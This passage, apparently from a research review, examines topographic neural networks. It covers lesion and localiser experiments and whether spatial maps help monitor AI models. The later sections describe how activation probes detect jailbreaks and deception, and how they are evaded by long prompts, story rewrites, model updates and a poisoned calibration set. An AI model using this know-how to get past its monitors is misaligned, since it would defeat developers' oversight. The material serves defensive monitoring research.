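The evidence that these groups are local is weak, because the researchers picked the 16 units by activation, and a boundary drawn on the sheet would not have picked out the same units. Sixteen units in a compact four-by-four block would be 2.14 grid steps apart on average. The chosen units were 9.95 steps apart with the strong penalty and 10.60 in the control, so the penalty closed only about 8% of the gap between the control and a compact block.

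The statistical evidence also depends on what counts as a separate test. Ranka and colleagues pooled 20 classes from each of three networks, which gave 60 measurements per setting and a p-value below 0.0001. But the 20 classes in one network share all its weights, so they are not independent tests of what the penalty does. When the researchers compared averages for each random start, they had only three pairs, and the p-value was 0.082. The effect may well be real, since the ratio with the strong penalty was 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97 in the three networks, but three starts are too few to be confident of its size.

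The ratio is also ambiguous because it can rise either when the chosen units gain influence or when random units lose it. Very active units tend to change more when an experimenter overwrites them, so the ratio could also rise if the penalty merely made activations more unequal. Comparing the chosen units with other equally active units would test this.

Ranka and colleagues call the groups "causally sufficient" for a class, which would mean that copying in the 16 activations makes the network name that class. Their test measured only how far a score moved, in either direction. They also didn't report whether the other classes' scores stayed the same, so the test provides little evidence about removing one function.

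A smaller, four-layer network reached a maximum ratio of only 1.42, with the weak penalty rather than the strong one. Ranka and colleagues suggest that the effect may need more layers. The two networks also differ in width, accuracy and length of training, and the smaller network had only one run per setting.

The paper's other positive result comes from sparse autoencoders and is internally inconsistent. The researchers report that the average number of active dictionary entries fell from 1,274 to 1,134 with the strong penalty, which they interpret as a possible reduction in superposition. But the autoencoder they describe keeps only the 32 strongest of its 2,048 entries for each input, so the average could not exceed 32. Either the autoencoder differed from the description or the count includes entries that the top-32 rule should have removed.

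If the counts are right, more than half of the dictionary was active at once, so the description was hardly sparse. A second autoencoder, which used a different sparsity rule, had about 1,300 of its 1,536 entries active without the penalty. The fall in the count is therefore poor evidence that the features became more separate, and the differences in accuracy that Ranka and colleagues identify weaken it further.

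### Stimulating a monkey's cortex with a model as guide

Position matters more when the target is a brain, because current from an electrode spreads through nearby tissue. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* used a TDANN to predict the effects of such currents. In the model, the added activity at a distance $d$ from the electrode is

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_0 + \gamma f,\ r_{\max})\,e^{-d/\ell}$$

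where $r_0$ is a baseline firing rate, $f$ is the pulse rate, $\gamma$ converts pulses into extra firing and $r_{\max}$ is a ceiling of 200 spikes per second. The length $\ell$ grows with the current. At a distance of $\ell$ the effect is 37% of its value at the electrode, and at three times that distance it is 5%. Without positions, the model could not make this calculation at all.

Researchers recorded responses to 4,000 images from grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. They slid a simulated grid over the model's sheet until its responses best matched each monkey's, which paired each real electrode with a place in the model. They then searched the model for combinations of electrode and images where stimulation should most strongly bias a choice between two pictures, and tested them in the animals.

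In the first experiment, the predicted and measured shifts in the monkeys' choices correlated at 0.58 and 0.53, but the shifts themselves were not significantly greater than zero. The second experiment offered more candidate sites but used only one monkey, because the other's implant was failing. Stimulation shifted that monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the predicted and measured shifts correlated at only 0.09.

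Each experiment therefore found only one of the two effects that a useful model should produce. The researchers also did not test randomly chosen sites and images for comparison, so the shift in the second experiment might have occurred without the model's guidance. They attribute the lack of further tests to the failing implants.

They also stimulated the model's own face region and used an image generator to turn the altered activity back into pictures. In one case a cat's tail became a second face, and in another a bear's face grew larger. Stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably produce such changes. These examples show that added activity can suggest a face, but not whether the model needs the region to recognise one.

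### Localisers in ordinary language models

Researchers can find and silence language units in ordinary language models, which have no spatial map. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and others selected units with the standard brain localiser for language, which contrasts sentences with lists of non-words. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, silencing the units the localiser selected harmed language performance more than silencing an equal number of other units.

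The syntactic agreement study applied the same method to narrower functions. Its researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers selected the top 1% of units using half of the pairs, set those units to zero, and used the other half to measure how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence.

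Silencing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76% in DeepSeek's model to 20.91% in Google's Gemma. The selection was consistent, with 63% to 95% of the units shared between the two halves of the data, depending on the phenomenon. But phenomena with more consistent units did not show larger drops in accuracy when those units were silenced.

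These drops show that the units matter for the phenomenon they were selected for. To show that they matter only for that phenomenon, researchers would have to test the others after the same lesion, and the overlaps suggest that some of those would be affected too. Pairs of phenomena that both concerned agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%, and agreement phenomena shared 6% to 8% with the rest of grammar. In Gemma, one unit was among the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena, so silencing it to remove one grammatical ability could affect dozens of others.

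Other functions have been harder to isolate. Jamaa and colleagues, whose localisers did no better than random selection, found that silencing the units from their mathematics localiser hurt performance on all three sets of questions about people's beliefs more than silencing those from their belief localiser. Both localisers were small, with ten stories in each condition of the belief test, and the researchers suggest that broader sets of stimuli might find better units.

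Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested that suggestion on 20 models with 1,400 new stimuli covering false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral judgements. In their statistical model, silencing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 compared with the intact models, but by only 0.06 compared with silencing control units, which the localisers had marked as irrelevant. Silencing the control units therefore did about three-quarters as much damage as silencing the selected ones.

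The remaining effect extended beyond reasoning about minds. The models' understanding of implied meaning declined about as much, which Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted because people may use the same abilities for both. But the models also got worse at tracking which object was in which box, a task that needs no theory of mind. Scores on general language tests did not clearly decline, although the results were too uncertain to establish that general language ability declined less than the understanding of implied meaning.

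### What zeroing does to a network

Some of this damage may come from how units are silenced. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that activations are rarely exactly zero in normal use. Setting them to zero can therefore give later layers inputs unlike any in training, and performance may fall because those layers malfunction.

A few outlier units make this worse. In some models, their activations are up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer, and even rounding them coarsely can ruin performance. A localiser that selects units with large differences in activation may pick these outliers just because their activations are large. Zeroing them would then damage the model whatever function the localiser was meant to find.

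Outliers can also distort the control lesion. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose as controls the units whose activations differed least between the two conditions. They called these units the least active, but a unit can be very active and still show no difference. Suppose unit A has an activation of 50 for every story, while unit B averages 1.0 for stories that involve beliefs and 0.5 for the rest. The localiser picks B, and A qualifies as a control. Setting B to zero changes its activation by at most about 1, while setting A to zero changes it by 50. The control lesion may then do more harm than the real one, even if A has nothing to do with either kind of story.

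Replacing each activation with its average over many inputs is gentler, because unit A would stay at 50. The grammar study repeated its lesions this way and still found larger losses than with random units. It also checked for outliers by randomly relabelling half of its grammatical sentences as ungrammatical and rerunning the localiser. If outliers had dominated the selection, the two halves of this meaningless contrast should have selected many of the same units, but they shared only about 1%. The objections therefore apply less to that study than to experiments that only zero units and compare them with unselective ones.

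Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with a value the unit actually takes on a related input. The dissociation study used it to find circuits, small sets of connections that can do a task while everything outside them carries activations from a different input. This tests whether a circuit is enough for the task, as well as whether the model needs it.

The study compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five formal tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five functional tasks tested its use, such as recalling a country's capital. Two circuits typically shared 11% of all the connections in either, so two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 20 in common. Tasks of the same type did not overlap much more than tasks of different types. But a circuit for one task could perform other tasks of the same type better than tasks of the other type.

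A model can therefore have two largely separate circuits that can perform some of the same functions, so removing one may reveal little about what the model needs.

### When later layers compensate

Redundancy can also appear during the lesion itself. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often changed its output in a way that partly made up for the loss. The model had not learned this from dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training, because the effect appeared even without it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar compensation after removing single attention heads in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between inputs.

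Some of the compensation occurs because transformers rescale the residual stream before reading it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, both of which support the correct answer, and the model divides them by their combined length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4. Setting the first unit to zero reduces the length to 4 and raises the second value from 0.8 to 1.0. The total falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, so rescaling alone makes up for a third of the loss.

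A small deficit is therefore as ambiguous in a network as in a brain. But in a network, unlike in a patient, an experimenter can check for compensation by measuring the effect twice, once with later layers free to respond and once with their outputs held at their pre-lesion values.

The layout of the sheet can also affect the outcome. Topo-Omni places successive layers side by side, so a patch can cross from one layer into the next and silence some of the units that might have compensated. TopoLM's sheets are separate, so a patch on one removes no units from the later ones. A lesion of the same size could therefore look more damaging in Topo-Omni even if both models separate their functions equally well.

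### Compact patches against scattered units

None of the experiments with topographic models compares removing a compact patch of units with removing an equally selective scattered set in both a topographic model and its control. This comparison would need several pairs of models, with the two models in each pair trained from the same random start to similar accuracy. Each random start should count as one observation, however many categories the experimenters test.

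Experimenters should arrange the control model's units into a map after training. Otherwise, a patch of its units would be little different from a random sample, and almost any topographic model would outperform the control.

They would then use half of the stimuli to choose two lesions in each model. One would be a compact patch, and the other would be a set of units scattered across the sheet, with the same number of units in each layer, average selectivity and typical activation size. Matching them would take care, because in a well-organised map most of the strongly selective units are inside the patch. The experimenters might have to use a patch that covers only part of the cluster and draw the scattered units from the rest of it and from smaller clusters elsewhere. They would replace the lesioned units' activations with values from unrelated inputs and use the other half of the stimuli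 to test several functions of similar difficulty.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The topographic model's patch gives the cleanest deficit of the four lesions | The map itself helps to isolate a function |
| Both lesions are cleaner in the topographic model, with no difference between patch and scattered set | Training changed the units, but their positions do not matter |
| All four lesions are equally clean | The map makes a function easier to see but no easier to remove |
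| Patches are less clean than scattered sets in both models | A boundary takes in too many neighbours with other functions |

The last result is quite likely if the localiser is accurate, because a list can leave out a body unit that sits among the face units, which a patch would have to include. A patch has the advantage when the localiser misses relevant units. For example, a localiser that used only photographs might miss units that respond to drawn faces. On a good map those units would probably lie near the other face units, so a patch would remove them too. The experimenters should therefore also test kinds of faces that the localiser didn't include, where choosing units by position could work better than choosing them from a list.

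## Whether a map makes a model easier to monitor

Monitors of AI agents mostly read text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for a second language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that text is becoming a less reliable guide, because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Activations are another source of evidence, and a map might make them easier to use.

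Building a monitor that reads activations takes five steps.

1. Choose a property, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack, and collect examples with and without it.
2. Find a signal in the activations that differs between the two groups.
3. Compute the signal on every token (a word or part of a word) and combine the results into a score.
4. Set a threshold, usually by deciding what share of harmless cases the monitor may flag.
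5. Recheck the threshold whenever the model changes.

### Averaging a patch of units

Suppose 100 units each prefer faces with a $d'$ of 0.36, the strength that AlKhamissi and colleagues report for Topo-Omni's face region. One such unit is nearly useless as a monitor. Averaging helps because the units share the same signal, while much of their noise differs. If the noise in any two units has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ units has

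$$d'_{\text{average}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumed value, 100 units give $0.36 \times \sqrt{100/10.9}$, or about 1.09.

If the units are scattered and the monitor can only average patches of 100 units, much as a scanner averages a voxel, a patch with ten face units and 90 others has a tenth of the signal and the same noise, so its $d'$ is only 0.11. On a good map, all 100 face units could lie in one patch, and the same monitor's $d'$ would be ten times higher.

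But model developers can read every unit, so they can use a list to find the 100 face units, average them and get 1.09 wherever the units are.

A probe can do even better by giving some units negative weights. In the scattered patch, the 90 other units have no face signal but share some noise with the ten face units. Subtracting the average of the 90 from the average of the ten cancels the shared noise and gives a $d'$ of 1.14. The table also shows the fraction of faces each method would catch if it raised a false alarm on 1% of other images, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

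| What the monitor computes | $d'$ | Faces caught |
|---|---|---|
| One face unit | 0.36 | 2.5% |
| Average of a patch with 10 face units and 90 others | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| Average of all 100 face units | 1.09 | 11% |
| The 10 face units minus the 90 others | 1.14 | 12% |
| All 100 face units minus 900 others | 3.6 | 90% |

The last row assumes that the whole layer shares the noise evenly, so a real probe would probably gain less. Still, units outside the face patch can help a face monitor even though they don't respond to faces.

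Topographic training could also make a patch's average a worse signal. Several of the losses reward correlation between neighbouring units, and some of that correlation may be shared noise. If the noise correlation within the patch rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the score for the average of the 100 face units would fall from 1.09 to 0.65.

### What a probe costs

A linear probe on 4,096 activations needs one multiplication and about one addition for each, or roughly 8,000 operations per token. A model with 8 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token. If a map let the probe read only 100 units, the probe would need about 200 operations. That would save one two-millionth of the model's computation.

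Even large probes take little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. They also tested probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. A monitor that read only one patch would therefore probably lose accuracy while saving almost no compute.

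Anthropic's full system uses a probe to screen all traffic and a separate language model to check suspicious exchanges. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests to be refused. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. The system uses 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous classifiers.

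### How well probes detect misuse and deception

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a linear direction for harmful intent in 12 language models, and 100 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were enough to fit it. It also describes a deployed classifier that had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts when it flagged 1% of harmless ones.

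Results for deception look better, at least in controlled tests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with an AUROC above 0.998. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on control responses, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

A monitor also has to give developers information they don't already have. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, at the same false-alarm rate, internal monitors detected harmful requests no better than signals from the model's own behaviour, such as its tendency to refuse.

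A probe's performance can collapse when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts, then tested them on several other kinds of prompt. One test used long prompts of up to about a million tokens, each with a request hidden among computer code. In another, a language model had rewritten the attacks as stories.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Story attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
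|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a monitoring prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts for much the same reason that the scattered patch did. If an attack takes up 90 of 900,000 tokens, averaging over the whole prompt shrinks its effect on the score ten-thousandfold. The second probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This fixed most of the problem without any training on long prompts, but it caused more false alarms.

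A map would not have prevented this failure, because it arranges the units in a layer, not the tokens in a prompt. It might conceivably help with the story attacks, which reword the same request, but only if topographic training made the signal itself more consistent, which moving the units closer together does not do.

### Sparse autoencoders as monitors

With a sparse autoencoder, a monitor can use a few dictionary entries that seem to represent the property being monitored, instead of thousands of units. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained two classifiers on plainly harmful and harmless prompts, one using all of a layer's activations and the other using only the entries related to refusal. It then tested them on a mix of plainly harmful prompts and adversarial ones, which disguise the request. The classifier that used all the activations treated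 both kinds as harmful, while the other clearly told them apart.

The researchers count this as a success for the sparse autoencoder, because its entries track whether the model's refusal mechanism is active. But a monitor for harmful requests should flag both kinds of prompt, as the ordinary classifier did. The sparse autoencoder would be better for detecting when an attack has bypassed the model's safeguards.

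Other comparisons are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) discusses an earlier study of synthetic bioweapons prompts in which probes on dictionary entries sometimes beat ordinary probes when they combined information from several tokens. The paper reports no consistent advantage in its own experiments. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent better, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

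Sparse autoencoders also take more compute. Computing all 65,536 entries of a dictionary from 4,096 activations takes about 540 million operations per token, or 3% of what a model with 8 billion weights uses. Their main attraction is that a person can guess what an entry represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. A person can interpret patches of units in a topographic map in a similar way, but a patch that responds to both faces and bodies is harder to label than an entry that responds to only one of them.

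### When an update moves the scores

A threshold that works on one version of a model can fail on the next. Shire and Kim set probes to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

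AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons, so checking it would have revealed almost nothing. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update raised every score by 1.3 standard deviations, AUROC would stay the same, but the share of harmless prompts above the threshold would rise from 1% to about 15%.

To repair the monitor, the developer keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the updated model and moves the threshold until the monitor flags 1% of them again. In all nine comparisons of the first phase, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels. But it requires a trustworthy set of prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with harmful prompts chosen to score highly, the reset monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

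### Giving knowledge a location in advance

With a topographic loss, training determines where each function goes, so someone has to find it afterwards. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the developer choose the location before training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method.

1. Reserve some units and attention heads in every block for a topic, such as biology.
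2. On text labelled as biology, run the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
3. On text labelled as something else, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. On text with no clear label, train the whole network normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero to remove the topic.

The fourth step matters because labels are never perfect. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the reserved weights were for Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish text still changed mostly those weights. Once part of the network handles Spanish well, more of the later learning about Spanish seems to happen there. A small share of that learning leaked into other weights, and the leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

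Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Learning everything else took about 6% more computation than usual. The removal was hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its former performance, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method, which changes the weights of a finished model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses a similar approach to confine memorised passages to chosen weights.

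Gradient routing has to start at the beginning of training, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. They added new experts and trained the model to move hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity into them. In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, deleting the new experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

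Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in other parts of the model, so the researchers followed the deletion with a light round of conventional unlearning. They then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, and its hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing unlearning method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing would give 25%.

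These studies tested removal, but the design could also be used for monitoring. The router already calculates how much weight each expert gets for every token. Jin and colleagues trained it to favour the new experts on hazardous text and avoid them on general text. A developer who kept those experts for authorised users could log the weight they receive with almost no extra computation.

Such a monitor would detect a topic, not an intention. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask about the same virus, and their questions could activate the same experts in the model. Assigning deception to chosen weights would be harder still, because the developer would first need to label text in which the model itself was deceiving someone. Text about deception, such as a detective story, is easy to find, but training on it would assign those weights the topic of deception rather than the model's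 own deceptive behaviour.

For knowledge that people can label, though, this is a more direct way to put the knowledge in a known location than topographic training. It has also worked in much larger models, and it needs only a list of the reserved weights, not a sheet.

### Where a map could still help

A picture of the sheet can help people notice patterns, but some differences are hard to see. Binhuraib and colleagues found that many units in the Topoformer had a highly significant preference for one side of a contrast, such as sentences about living or non-living things, but the average activity across the sheet was very similar for both sides. Someone comparing the two pictures would hardly see a difference without subtracting one from the other. A person also can't watch a new picture for every token, so visual inspection is better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than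 to continuous monitoring.

Maps could be more useful for showing what fine-tuning has changed. Separately trained models may have incompatible maps, but a fine-tuned model starts with the original model's weights, so at first every unit has the same role and position in both. A developer could run the same prompts through both models and colour each unit on the map by the difference in its activation. A small change shared by many neighbouring units would stand out as a patch.

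Shire and Kim tested a simpler way to check model updates, which uses only the mean and spread of a probe's scores on stored harmless prompts. It caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. However, it can only reveal changes that affect an existing probe, whereas the picture could show a change nobody had thought to look for. An ordinary model could provide the same picture if someone arranged its units into a map before fine-tuning. In either case, fine-tuning without the topographic loss might gradually break up the map.

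The strongest argument for a map is probably that it allows compact logs. A company may want to record activations now and decide later what to look for, perhaps after an incident. Storing 4,096 activations from a single layer at two bytes each takes about 8 gigabytes per million tokens. If the units form a 64-by-64 sheet, the company could store only the averages of 64 square patches, which would take about 130 megabytes.

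How much of the signal would survive this compression depends on the layout. If we assume this time that the units' noise is independent, a monitor that reads all of 100 selective units with a $d'$ of 0.36 each reaches a $d'$ of 3.6. The table shows the highest $d'$ possible from 64 stored numbers.

| What the company stores | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Patch averages, with the selective units in a ten-by-ten block | 2.25 to 3.06 |
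| Patch averages, with the selective units scattered | About 0.7 |
| 64 random mixtures of all the units | About 0.45 |

The range in the first row depends on how the patch boundaries cut through the block. The map preserves most of the signal, and the company doesn't need to know in advance which signal will matter. But the company could get much the same benefit from an ordinary model by sorting the units into 64 groups with correlated activations and storing each group's average. If it already knows what it wants to detect, it can store a probe's score, which is a single number.

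Patch averages might also help when examples are scarce. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit ten examples perfectly by using accidental differences between them. A probe on 64 patch averages has far fewer ways to do this, so it might generalise better if the signal fills a patch. The right comparison would again be an ordinary model with its units grouped by correlation.

A map could also guide the response to an alarm. The system might suppress the region involved and let the model continue instead of ending the conversation. That requires the region to have only one function. The lesion experiments also have not yet shown that suppressing a compact patch works better than suppressing a list of units.

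### No test on deception so far

No one appears to have published a test of a topographic model on deception, refusal or any other property a safety monitor would look for. The Topoformer's tests cover the tone of film reviews, grammar and broad differences in meaning.

The result most relevant to detecting deception is Topo-Omni's region for theory of mind, which benefited less from the map than the visual regions did. It has 598 units with a $d'$ of 0.15. If their noise correlation were 0.1, averaging them would give a $d'$ of about 0.47, which would catch 3% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A probe with well-chosen weights could do better, but it wouldn't need the map. Reasoning about other people's beliefs is also a poor sign of deception, because a model does it when it explains a joke or comforts someone.

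The models that most need monitoring are also much larger than Topo-Omni or the language models that Deb and colleagues trained, and nobody knows whether the larger models' more abstract functions would form clusters.

Even if a deception region existed, finding it would take a localiser, which needs examples of the model deceiving and not deceiving. A developer could use the same examples to train a probe, which would already be a working monitor. The region would add something only if it also responded to kinds of deception missing from those examples. To test this, a developer could leave out one kind of deception, such as lies about the model's own actions, when choosing the region and training the probe, then compare how well each detects those lies in both a topographic model and its control.
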